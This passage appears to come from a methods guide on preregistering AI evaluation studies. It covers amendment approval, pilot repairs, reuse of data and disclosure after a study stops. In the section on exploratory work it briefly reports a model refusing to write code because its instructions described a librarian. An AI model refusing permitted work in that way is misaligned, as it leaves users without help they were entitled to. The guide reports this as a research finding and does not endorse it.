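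| A computer fault before any data are read | Yes, within a preset retry limit | Unchanged |
| A hypothesis tested in the pilot | Yes, as exploration | Exploratory, until a new registration and fresh data |
| Enough suitable cases to test the hypothesis | After a redesign | Confirmatory, if the new run has its own registration |

Someone outside the team should approve amendments without seeing how results differ between the arms. In the persona study, the lead researcher signed them, which created a record, but the lead researcher also wanted the study to go ahead. For a small team, a colleague from another project may be enough. An amendment may narrow a claim, repair a fault or add a safeguard. If it lowers a pass mark that the study has just missed, the team should run a new pilot of the repaired design at the new mark, and give a reason for the lower mark that does not depend on the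 missed result.

A team cannot use the data that prompted a change to confirm that the change was right. If a pilot suggests a new hypothesis, the team needs new answers, and preferably new questions, to test it. If the pilot only reveals a broken tool, the team can repair it and reuse the tasks, as long as nobody has tuned the models or prompts on them. Fitted instruments such as Tran's probe always need questions that were not used to fit them.

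A team can run one new pilot after each documented repair. If it has changed nothing, it should pool the new tasks with the old ones to avoid getting extra chances to pass by luck. A limit of two repairs under one registration seems sensible, though the number is a convention. After that, the team should redesign the study and register it again. Nicolaysen set a similar limit for the benchmark's answer key. Checks had found errors in the first three locked versions, so the fourth was final, and any later errors went on a public list.

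After a stop, the team should publish:

- The pass mark, who set it and when.
- The result of every pilot, including those before a repair.
- Each amendment, with its date, its reason and what the team had seen by then.
- The hypotheses that it did not test, labelled as untested.
- Any result that it computed despite the stop, labelled as exploratory.

A page or two is enough, and it can go in the registry if no journal wants it.

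### The burden on exploratory work

Researchers can fairly object that this slows the work that produces new ideas. Nobody knew in advance that a model would decline to write code because its instructions described a librarian. A team that needs a signature for every new prompt will try fewer prompts and so notice fewer unexpected results.

Panossian's study partly supports the objection. It had 13 validity checks per stage, sealed plans and several kinds of timestamp, and these procedures caused the three timeouts. Success also required passing all 108 criteria, which is an extreme standard. If each criterion had an independent 99% chance of passing, all of them would pass only 34% of the time. The criteria overlap, so the true figure would be higher, but most teams would still benefit more from a few well-chosen checks.

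However, the rules apply only to studies that claim to confirm something. Tran explored freely after both hypotheses had failed, and needed to register again only to present one of the findings as confirmed. An exploratory team can change its prompts every hour if it says so and counts the changes. Before an expensive exploratory run, it still makes sense to submit an empty answer and check the baseline score, since a broken grader misleads exploratory teams too. These checks take minutes and need no approval.
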